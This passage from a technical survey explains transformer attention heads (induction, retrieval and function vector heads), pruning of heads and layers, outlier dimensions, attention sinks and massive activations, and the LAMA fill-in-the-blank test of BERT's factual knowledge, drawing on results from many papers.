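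Researchers find these heads by feeding a model *s* random tokens followed by the same tokens again. The score of a head is

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1}A_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

where *A* is its grid of attention weights. If the sequence is "cup seven green door cup seven green", *s* is 4, and the formula averages the weights from the second "cup" to the first "seven", from the second "seven" to the first "green", and from the second "green" to "door". Weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give a score of 0.8. Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict the second half from grammar or meaning. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 heads with scores above 0.3 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

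Research on BERT had already shown that single heads specialise. Later work added an account of composition, in which one head writes information that a head in a later layer uses to decide where to attend. Vig and colleagues had tested heads causally in 2020 by changing attention weights in GPT-2, and such tests became a routine part of these later accounts. For example, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions on artificial sequences to chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

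### Heads that copy names and facts

Wang, Variengien and colleagues applied this approach to ordinary English in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The model had to supply "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a task that Sutter and colleagues later borrowed. The smallest standard GPT-2 gets about 80 per cent of such sentences right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes. Name-mover heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output, and S-inhibition heads suppress the repeated name, "John", so that the model outputs "Mary".

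The researchers checked whether these heads could reproduce the model's behaviour on their own, whether the list was complete, and whether it included any unnecessary heads. The tests supported the explanation but showed that parts of it were missing. Clark's method could have found a head that attends to names, but it could not have shown how other heads influence which name that head copies.

Newer models also have heads that copy from much longer texts. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified them by hiding a short fact, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and asking the model about it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes the scoring rule. A head counts as copying a token if the model outputs that token while the head attends to it more than to any other. A head that copies 7 of the needle's 10 tokens scores 0.7. Clark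 also used the most attended token, but compared it with a treebank instead of the model's output.

Retrieval heads typically make up less than 5 per cent of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). A 2024 study found that models kept the same retrieval heads after further training on long texts or on chat.

### Which heads learn from examples

Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a language model can answer "Cairo" without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argued that induction heads play a major role in this ability, partly because they appear during training just as models become better at using earlier text. But an induction head cannot produce this answer by copying, because "Cairo" does not appear in the prompt.

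Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task itself, such as naming a country's capital. To find the function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many correct prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted the average output, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

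Yin and Steinhardt removed selected heads from 12 decoders with 70 million to 7 billion parameters by replacing each head's output with its average across tasks. Removing function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Removing induction heads also reduced it, but some heads scored highly as both types. When they kept the strongest function vector heads, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

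The earlier study instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads did matter more on that measure in all but the smallest models, which explains much of the apparent conflict.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, so Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

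Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the connection by training a 1-billion-parameter model without any training signal from tokens an induction head could predict, which were 31.7 per cent of the total. After 5,000 steps, this model repeated random sequences with 13.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for a normal model and 93.5 per cent for one trained without signal from the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

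Yet the altered model learned from examples about as well as the normal one. At the end of training, it scored 19.5 per cent on 34 tasks such as naming capitals, and the normal model scored 20.6. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples that had the same answer as the question, the altered model scored 22.1 per cent and the normal model 15.1, so part of the normal model's success had come from copying. The altered model still developed some weak induction heads, so the experiment cannot rule out that they help. But a model can evidently learn tasks from examples without strong induction heads suddenly appearing.

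## How many attention heads and layers can be removed

Timkey and Linzen found that redirecting four syntactic heads in GPT-2 changed its predictions only modestly. Two groups had already found in May 2019 that a trained transformer can lose many of its heads and perform almost as well.

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) studied a large English-to-French translation model and BERT-base fine-tuned on natural language inference. The translation model has an encoder for the English sentence and a decoder for the French one, each with its own attention heads. A third set of heads carries information from the encoder to the decoder.

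"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" first removed one head at a time by replacing its output with zeros. Only 8 of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder made a statistically significant difference when removed, and in 4 of those cases the translations improved. The paper then tested keeping only the best head in a single layer. In BERT this never made a significant difference. In the translation model's last layer of encoder-to-decoder attention, it lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, by 13.6 points from the full model's 36.

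### Scoring heads by their gradients

To remove heads from all layers at once, Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate *ξ*ₕ, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off. BERT-base has 144 gates, too many to try every combination. They therefore estimated a head's importance from how strongly the model's loss responds to a small change in its gate:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\text{Att}_h(x)^{T}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\,\text{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

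*L*(*x*) is the loss on example *x*, Attₕ(*x*) is the head's output, and 𝔼ₓ is the average over examples. The second form follows from the chain rule and uses gradients that ordinary training computes anyway, so one pass through the data scores every head.

Here are three invented heads from the same layer, with their gradients on four sentences:

| Head | Gradients | Plain average | Importance |
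|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, −0.4, 0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 0.35 |
| B | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

A negative gradient means that the head reduces the loss on that sentence. Head C is pruned first, then B. Head A has strong effects in both directions, which would cancel out without the absolute value. But a head that increased the loss on every sentence would also score highly and be kept. The score is also only an approximation, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change to the gate, while pruning closes it completely.

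Michel and colleagues rescaled the heads' importance scores within each layer, then removed the lowest-scoring heads in steps of 10 per cent, without retraining. Performance stayed almost flat until they had removed about 20 per cent of the translation model's heads and 40 per cent of BERT's, then dropped sharply. When the task was judging film reviews, they could remove up to 60 per cent of BERT's heads. So although most heads can be removed individually, a model usually can't do without all of them at once.

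Removing more than 60 per cent of the encoder-to-decoder heads ruined the translations, but the model still scored around 30 BLEU without 80 per cent of the self-attention heads in either the encoder or the decoder. In a smaller translation model, heads were about equally important after the first two passes through the training data, but by the tenth pass many were much less important than the rest.

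### Learning which gates to close

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let training choose the heads. Their translation models had 48 encoder heads. Ideally, the training objective would include a penalty for each open gate, but the number of open gates changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. They therefore made each gate *gᵢ* random, with a learned probability of being exactly zero, and penalised the expected number of gates that were not:

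$$L=L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{48}\left(1-P(g_i=0)\right)$$

Three heads whose probabilities of being off are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would add 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.5 to the sum. A larger *λ* closes more gates. Nearly every gate ended up almost always open or almost always closed, so the researchers could delete the closed heads.

They started from a trained model and continued training the encoder with the gates in place. They froze the decoder so that it could not compensate for the deleted heads. On the standard English-to-Russian data, the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU points of the full model with only 10 of its 48 heads. On film subtitles, keeping only 4 heads lowered the score by 0.25 points.

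Before pruning, Voita and colleagues had identified three kinds of specialised head:

- **Positional** heads gave their highest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90 per cent of the time.
- **Syntactic** heads followed a grammatical relation, such as verb to object, clearly better than a fixed-distance rule.
- **Rare-word** heads, one in the first layer of each model, attended to the least frequent words in the sentence.

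These heads were pruned last. The subtitle model still had every function when 17 heads were left. With fewer heads, some positional heads also began to track syntactic relations.

The continued training probably explains why so few heads were enough. Michel's translation model lost about 6 BLEU points when its encoder kept 20 per cent of its heads without retraining, although the two models differ in other ways. Extra heads also seem to help during training. Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads of a model, including the decoder's. The full model scored 29.6 BLEU, the version pruned to 26 heads scored 28.9, and a model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads scored 28.4.

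### Higher scores with heads disabled

Disabling heads sometimes improved fine-tuned versions of BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled single heads by making their attention uniform, which could raise the score on every task, from 0.1 points on sentence similarity to 1.2 on paraphrases. Disabling the whole first layer's attention raised accuracy on RTE, a small inference dataset, by 3.2 points. On two larger datasets, disabling a layer could lower the score by up to 0.2 points.

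Some of these gains may be due to chance, because the best of 144 heads will usually look good on the data used to select it. This does not explain why disabling a random head helped on average on RTE and the paraphrase task. These were the two smallest datasets, so fine-tuning may have left some heads adding noise. Disabling a head is also milder than deleting it, because a disabled head still passes on an average of all the tokens.

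### Fine-tuning the rejected parts

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, tested whether the heads that pruning removes are useless. They extended Michel's score to feed-forward layers and removed parts of fine-tuned BERT-base as long as the model kept 90 per cent of its performance. The remaining parts formed a "good" subnetwork. They built a "bad" subnetwork of the same size from the removed parts, adding randomly chosen parts of the good one if there were too few. They reset each subnetwork to its pretrained weights and fine-tuned it again.

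Randomly chosen subnetworks mostly did about as well as the good ones. The bad ones did worse, but still matched older models on average across nine tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| LSTM with ELMo vectors | 0.68 |
| Bad subnetwork of BERT | 0.67 |
| LSTM with GloVe vectors | 0.66 |
| Random subnetwork of BERT with random weights | 0.52 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.42 |

The label "bad" exaggerates the contrast, because good subnetworks usually contained over half of the model, so a bad one of equal size had to include some of the same parts. But pretraining clearly mattered, since the same architecture with random weights scored 15 points lower.

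The heads that survived varied between fine-tuning runs. Across five runs on the same task, agreement on which heads survived was only 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Heads that survived every run were no more likely than others to have the varied attention patterns that might reflect linguistic structure (the correlation was 0.015).

This seems to contradict Voita's finding that interpretable heads survive, partly because the two groups classified heads differently. Many of the surviving heads in BERT attended to neighbouring tokens. Voita and colleagues counted such heads as specialised, while Prasanna and colleagues counted them as having no evident linguistic role. The tasks also differed, and translation may depend more on syntax than classification does.

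### Why a removable head may still be in use

If two heads supply the same information about the subject of a sentence, removing either one has no effect, but removing both causes errors. A test that removes one head at a time would wrongly class both as idle. Retraining lets a model compensate even more, as when Voita's positional heads also began to track syntactic relations.

Other parts of the network can also compensate for missing heads. Prasanna and colleagues kept 22 per cent of heads when they pruned only heads, but had to keep 49 per cent when they also pruned feed-forward layers. A head's importance therefore depends on what else is left in the network. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites a newer study that used learned gates and likewise found that heads can help or interfere depending on the context.

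The task may also be too easy to reveal what a head contributes. In Kovaleva's experiments, the models for sentence similarity and RTE relied on the same two heads, which attended to words that occurred in both sentences. If comparing words is enough for most examples, a model can lose the heads that track grammar without scoring lower. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that their "bad" subnetworks did well because the tasks were easy, not because every part of BERT contains linguistic knowledge.

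The share of a model that can be removed varies widely between tasks. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) removed individual weights instead of heads and fine-tuned the rest. BERT-base could lose 90 per cent of its weights without a noticeable drop in scores when matching Quora questions, but only 40 per cent when finding answers in Wikipedia passages.

### Removing whole layers

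From 2024, researchers removed entire layers from much larger decoders, mainly to make them cheaper to run. Residual connections make this possible, because if a layer adds little to the hidden state, the next layer receives nearly the same input without it. *ShortGPT* (2024) ranked layers by how much they change the hidden state and removed those that change it least. It kept about 90 per cent of performance after removing about 25 per cent of the parameters.

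Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the block of *n* consecutive layers that changes the direction of the hidden state least:

$$d=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}\right)$$

Here *x*⁽ˡ⁾ is the last token's hidden state as it enters layer ℓ. The distance is 0 if the direction stays the same and 0.5 if it turns by a right angle. The smallest distances were usually among the deeper layers, excluding the last. After deleting the block, the researchers repaired the model with a little further training on web text.

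As layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed nearly flat and then suddenly fell to the level of guessing. The fall came after 45 to 55 per cent of the layers were removed from Llama-2 models, 35 per cent from Mistral 7B and about 20 per cent from Qwen models. Larger models generally tolerated more pruning. *DeltaLLM* (2025) also found that removing layers did more damage to the small model Phi 3.5 than an earlier study had reported for a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

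Attention layers are easier to remove than feed-forward layers. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) found that deleting a third of the attention layers from the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 lowered average performance by 1.8 per cent, while deleting feed-forward layers lowered it much more. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation, finding that the redundant heads are the many in the higher layers that direct surplus attention to the first token.

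*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped layers one at a time and found that nearly all of them, including the deeper ones, mattered for predicting the current token. Layers in the second half depended little on each other's outputs, which may be why a model often still works when some of them are removed.

### Reasoning fails before knowledge

Gromov and colleagues found that removing any layers reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, even for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. Accuracy on MMLU stayed flat after pruning even when the model wrote out its reasoning first, so the length of the answers does not seem to be the cause.

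Removing layers harms performance on harder problems even more. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, found that as layers were removed from Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on MMLU declined gradually, while its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, collapsed after one layer was removed and was near zero after 10 per cent were. In separate tests with fixed limits on reasoning length, the model was less affected by losing one layer, but after losing two or three it no longer benefited from reasoning for longer. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples did not restore this benefit. Pruned models often got stuck in loops, rechecking the same case or repeating the same deduction.

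Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers written by the original versions. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90 per cent of its performance on classification tests but only 63 per cent on tests that required it to write an answer. Even when they trained all the weights of pruned models on GSM8K's own training problems, a large gap remained:

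| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

Pruning also impaired basic arithmetic. On questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", which need only a one-digit answer, average accuracy fell from 72.5 to 29 per cent after pruning and recovered to 51.1 per cent after retraining. In one word problem, a pruned model correctly set up the multiplication of 32 by 6 but gave the result as 364. Pruned models also made more mistakes in closing brackets in computer code, whereas removing a single layer usually did little harm to summaries.

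Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to a model's ability to recall facts. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half of Qwen3-8B's individual weights with WANDA, a common pruning method. They considered only questions that the original model could answer both with and without a list of options. For 39 per cent of these questions in Swahili and 12 per cent in English, the pruned model could still pick the right option but no longer produced the answer without the list. In these cases, the answer's first token typically still ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions, so the knowledge was weaker but not gone.

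### Heads on harder tasks

These results come from removing layers or individual weights. Deleting a layer also deletes its feed-forward network, so the results do not directly show how many heads a model needs for reasoning. The best evidence that a large decoder has dispensable heads comes from *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), which removed about 70 per cent of the heads from OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model, with little loss on 14 tasks that the model performed from examples in the prompt. The heads that mattered overlapped with the model's induction heads.

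There is good evidence that most heads can be removed for translation and many short-answer tasks, especially if the model can retrain, but not for multi-step reasoning. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (Sheth, Lin and colleagues, 2026) disabled heads one at a time on reasoning problems and used the resulting scores to decide which weights to remove. This usually preserved reasoning better than the pruning method WANDA when removing 10 to 20 per cent of the weights, but its advantage was limited at 50 per cent.

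Importance scores may be less reliable for reasoning models. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored neurons by their effect on the final answer token, the natural choice for a mathematics problem. Pruning by this score destroyed reasoning accuracy but barely changed how well the models predicted ordinary text. The effects of individual neurons also cancelled each other out, so the study could not reliably attribute importance to groups of fewer than about 100 neurons.

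## Attention to separator tokens and outsized vector dimensions

One possible reason BERT can lose so many heads is that a head often has nothing to contribute. A head that links objects to their verbs, for example, has nothing to link at a comma. But its attention weights still have to add up to 1, and in BERT much of that weight goes to punctuation and the separator token, SEP.

Clark and colleagues measured attention to the separator token, SEP, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, most of them 128 tokens long. Each passage contained two SEP tokens, so each token would receive 1/128 of the total if attention were spread evenly. In layers 6 to 10, SEP received over half of all attention. Heads in early layers favoured CLS, and those in the last layers favoured full stops and commas. The pattern persisted after fine-tuning. Kovaleva and colleagues found that on most tasks, CLS attended most to SEP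 in the last layer.

### A way to do nothing

Clark and colleagues proposed that attending to SEP is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. If SEP instead collected a summary of the passage for other heads to use, heads should attend from SEP to the whole passage, but they found that over 90 per cent of the attention from SEP went to SEP tokens. For example, head 8-10, which links objects to verbs, mostly attends to SEP from words that are not nouns. Clark and colleagues also computed how strongly BERT's loss responds to small changes in each attention weight. From layer 5 upwards, where attention to SEP becomes high, changing it made very little difference to the loss.

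This leaves open how a token can receive over half of the attention and have so little effect. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that a head's output also depends on the vectors it averages:

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here *αᵢⱼ* is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*, and *f*(*x*) is the hidden state *x* after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. A token's contribution is therefore the length of *αf*(*x*), not *α* alone. Take two tokens with invented numbers:

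| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Contribution | Its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |
| sold | 0.1 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.3) | 0.30 |

SEP has nine times the attention weight of "sold" but contributes less than a third as much to the head's output. If the weight on SEP rose to 0.99, the head's output would shrink to (0.099, 0.03), and the residual connection would pass on the token's hidden state almost unchanged.

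In BERT-base, the contributions of SEP, CLS and punctuation were generally small despite their large weights. For SEP, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so they tended to cancel out. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones, but their attention weights showed no such pattern. These results strongly support the no-op idea and mean that attention weights can greatly exaggerate the influence of some tokens.

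### Hidden states in a narrow cone

BERT's hidden states are crowded into a narrow cone, a property known as anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared hidden states using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. If hidden states pointed in all directions equally, randomly chosen words would have an average similarity of 0. GPT-2's hidden states were also anisotropic, with an average of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy was inherent in the way these models take account of context, or at least a by-product of it.

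Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found a simpler cause by splitting the similarity into one term per dimension:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_iv_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Let *u* be (1, −1, 10) and *v* be (−1, 1, 10). Their cosine similarity is (−1 − 1 + 100) / 102, or 0.96, so they look nearly identical. Without the third dimension they are exact opposites, with a similarity of −1.

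Real models behaved much like this. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 accounted for over 99 per cent of the average similarity. In layer 11 of BERT, removing one dimension produced similarities that explained only 4.6 per cent of the variation in the original ones. These dimensions, which Timkey and van Schijndel call rogue dimensions, respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

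The remedy is to subtract each dimension's average and divide by its standard deviation. After this, similarities between word vectors agreed better with human ratings in almost every layer, and the last layers did about as well as the middle ones. Some of the apparent loss of word meaning near the top of these models was therefore an artefact of cosine similarity.

### Forty-eight parameters out of 110 million

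Setting rogue dimensions to zero in the last layer hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet, though it mattered more in BERT. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found that disabling such dimensions throughout a network does far more damage. The normalisation step at the end of each layer rescales the vector, then multiplies each dimension by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. In BERT-base, both values are unusually large for dimensions 308 and 381 in many layers. Setting these values to zero for both dimensions in all 12 layers changes only 48 parameters.

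The table gives the loss on masked-word prediction, where lower is better:

| Model | Parameters changed | Full model | Random dimensions disabled | Outlier dimensions disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled two outsized dimensions in a fine-tuned BERT-base, its accuracy on natural language inference fell by 27.9 points, although the model can do without many of its attention heads. Disabling the same dimensions before fine-tuning lowered scores by at most 2.9 points on any task. BERT evidently relies on these dimensions but can learn to do without them.

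Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, linked outlier dimensions to attention to separator tokens. In both BERT and RoBERTa, a token's values in these dimensions correlated with how often it had occurred in the pretraining data. When the researchers disabled the outlier dimensions, the heads' concentrated attention to special tokens and punctuation disappeared.

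To test whether frequency was the cause, they trained three smaller BERT models on differently prepared text and measured accuracy on natural language inference:

| Training text | Full model | Without its most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| SEP after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many SEP tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| SEP after every sentence, many common words replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

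The last row supports the frequency explanation, though that model was also worse overall, which may account for part of the difference. The middle row fits less well, because making SEP rarer left an outlier whose removal did more damage. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the model depended more on this outlier because it had no others.

### Outliers and 8-bit compression

Outliers became a practical problem when engineers tried to store large models' numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. A simple method divides every number by the largest one, multiplies by 127 and rounds. The values 0.2, −0.6 and 1.0 become 25, −76 and 127, and converting them back gives almost the original numbers. If the list contains an outlier of 60, the same three values become 0, −1 and 2, and converting them back turns 0.2 into 0 and −0.6 into −0.47.

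In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that such outliers affected every layer of decoders with about 6.7 billion parameters or more. In a model of that size, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six dimensions. They kept those dimensions in 16 bits and compressed the other 99.9 per cent of values to 8 bits. In a 13-billion-parameter model, simple 8-bit compression raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 12.45 to 19.08, while the new method left it at 12.45. Dettmers and colleagues credited the work on BERT, including the studies by Kovaleva, Timkey and Puccetti.

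### How doing nothing creates outliers

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, proposed a mechanism that links outliers to the no-op. In a fine-tuned BERT-base, over 97 per cent of the outliers they recorded in two of the last layers were at SEP, full stops and commas. Their explanation has four steps:

1. To leave a token unchanged, a head puts nearly all its attention on an uninformative token with a small value vector.
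2. This requires a large gap between attention scores. With two tokens, a gap of 5 still leaves 0.7 per cent of the weight on the other token, and no finite gap reduces it to zero.
3. Normalisation shrinks large values before they reach the head, so the preceding feed-forward layer has to produce an enormous one.
4. Because the unwanted weight never reaches zero, training keeps pushing the outlier higher.

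If this is right, a model with an easier way to do nothing should not need outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT with two alternatives. Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off anything below zero, so small weights become exactly zero. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{output}=\text{sigmoid}(G(x))\odot\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

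*G* is a small network that computes one number per token and head, the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ means that it scales that token's output. The results for BERT-base were:

| Attention | Largest activation | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| Clipped softmax | 21.5 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| Gated | 39.2 | 4.45 | 4.65 |

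This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the attention mechanism removed most of the outlier problem. Clipping failed on OPT, a small decoder, and the researchers could not explain why, but gating worked there too. They credited Clark's group with the no-op idea and cited both of Kovaleva's studies. They did not cite Kobayashi's group, which had already found that SEP tokens have large attention weights but small vectors.

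### Attention sinks and massive activations

The same behaviour appears in large decoders. To save memory in long conversations, a system can keep the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that the model's predictions become far worse as soon as the first tokens drop out. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered more than their content.

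Xiao and colleagues called these tokens attention sinks. They also explained them by the softmax's need to put surplus attention somewhere. A decoder's first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it. In an appendix, they showed that SEP plays this role in BERT. They cited Bondarenko, but not Clark, Kovaleva or Kobayashi.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) connected attention sinks with extreme values in the hidden states. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 values were this extreme, always in the same two dimensions, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Setting those four to zero reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 69.0 to 36.8 per cent. Setting them to their averages changed almost nothing, so they act as constants and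 carry no information about the text.

Sun and colleagues distinguish massive activations, which occur at very few tokens, from Dettmers' outlier features, which occur at many tokens. In two LLaMA2 models, the two never occurred in the same dimension. BERT seems to have something like both. Up to 95 per cent of tokens had unusually large values in the dimensions Kovaleva studied, whereas Bondarenko's outliers were concentrated at separators and punctuation.

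Massive activations can also cause failures in ordinary use. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that in Gemma-3 they exceeded 65,536, roughly the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold, and became infinities.

Later papers often start the history with large models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations to Dettmers, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) cites Xiao's group and a study of vision models for observing attention sinks.

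### Gates and learned sinks

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single input dimension of one feed-forward network controls whether they appear.

It is less clear whether massive activations cause attention sinks. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations attract attention to their tokens. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) describes the reverse influence during training. When many tokens attend to the same one, their training signals also converge on it, which may make its activations grow. Gating weakens these signals.

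*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tested gates in much larger models than Bondarenko's. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) summarises the results for a model with 15 billion parameters. A separate gate for each head cut attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. A gate shared by all heads also reduced the activations but left 30.1 per cent of attention on the first token, so sinks can persist without massive activations. The gated model also handled long texts better, scoring 58.8 on a test with 128,000 tokens, while the ordinary model scored 31.7.

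Another solution gives the softmax somewhere else to put the surplus:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here *sⱼ* is the attention score of token *j*, and *b* is a learned number that acts like the score of an imaginary token with no value vector. If three real tokens have scores of 0 and *b* is 3, the imaginary token receives 87 per cent of the attention and the head's output is close to zero. Xiao and colleagues had tried a version with *b* fixed at 0, but their model still relied partly on the first tokens.

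*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) found that adding a learned sink term to a model with 124 million parameters reduced the first token's share of attention to 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has such a term and puts 34 to 48 per cent of its attention on it. The sink term replaces the first token in this role, but a large share of the model's attention still has no effect, much as Clark and colleagues had proposed for BERT.

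## What fill-in-the-blank tests show about factual knowledge

BERT's training text contains facts as well as grammar. Filling the blank in "Dante was born in ___" with "Florence" takes some knowledge of Dante, and BERT was trained to fill blanks like this throughout English Wikipedia. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) used this task in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* to test how many facts BERT could supply without a probe or fine-tuning. Their test, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), started a long argument about whether a correct answer means the model has stored the fact.

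### Facts as sentences with a blank

LAMA treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, "born in" and Florence. Petroni and colleagues wrote one template for each relation, inserted the subject and masked the object. The model's answer is the word with the highest probability:

$$\hat o=\arg\max_{o\in V}P\left(o\mid t_r(s)\right)$$

Here *tᵣ*(*s*) is the template for relation *r* with the subject *s* filled in, and *V* is a list of about 21,000 tokens that all the tested models share. The score, precision at one, is the fraction of facts for which this top answer is correct, averaged over relations. Objects must be single tokens, because methods for generating longer answers have their own settings that would affect the score.

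The table gives precision at one in per cent for the four sources of facts:

| Source | Facts | Most common answer | BERT-large | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE (places and dates of birth, places of death) | 5,527 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 7.6 |
| T-REx (41 relations from the database Wikidata) | 34,039 | 22.0 | 32.3 | 33.8 |
| ConceptNet (common sense, such as "Ravens can fly") | 11,458 | 4.8 | 19.2 | – |
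| SQuAD (questions rewritten as statements) | 305 | – | 17.4 | 37.5 |

For the first two sources, the comparison system was a relation extractor, a program that builds a database of facts from text. It received sentences known to state the tested facts. It also got credit for finding the right object in a sentence even if it attached that object to the wrong subject. Without this help, it scored only 1.2 and 6.1 per cent. For SQuAD, the comparison system was DrQA, which searches Wikipedia for the answer.

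BERT-large did well against the extractor, but less well against the rule of always giving a relation's most common answer. It scored 74.5 per cent on one-to-one relations, such as capitals, where the rule scored 1.8 per cent, but 24.3 per cent on many-to-many relations, such as shared borders, where the rule scored 22.0 per cent.

BERT-large correctly predicts that Anatoly Alexine was born in Moscow. This example is a useful test case for the objections that followed.

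### Guessing from names

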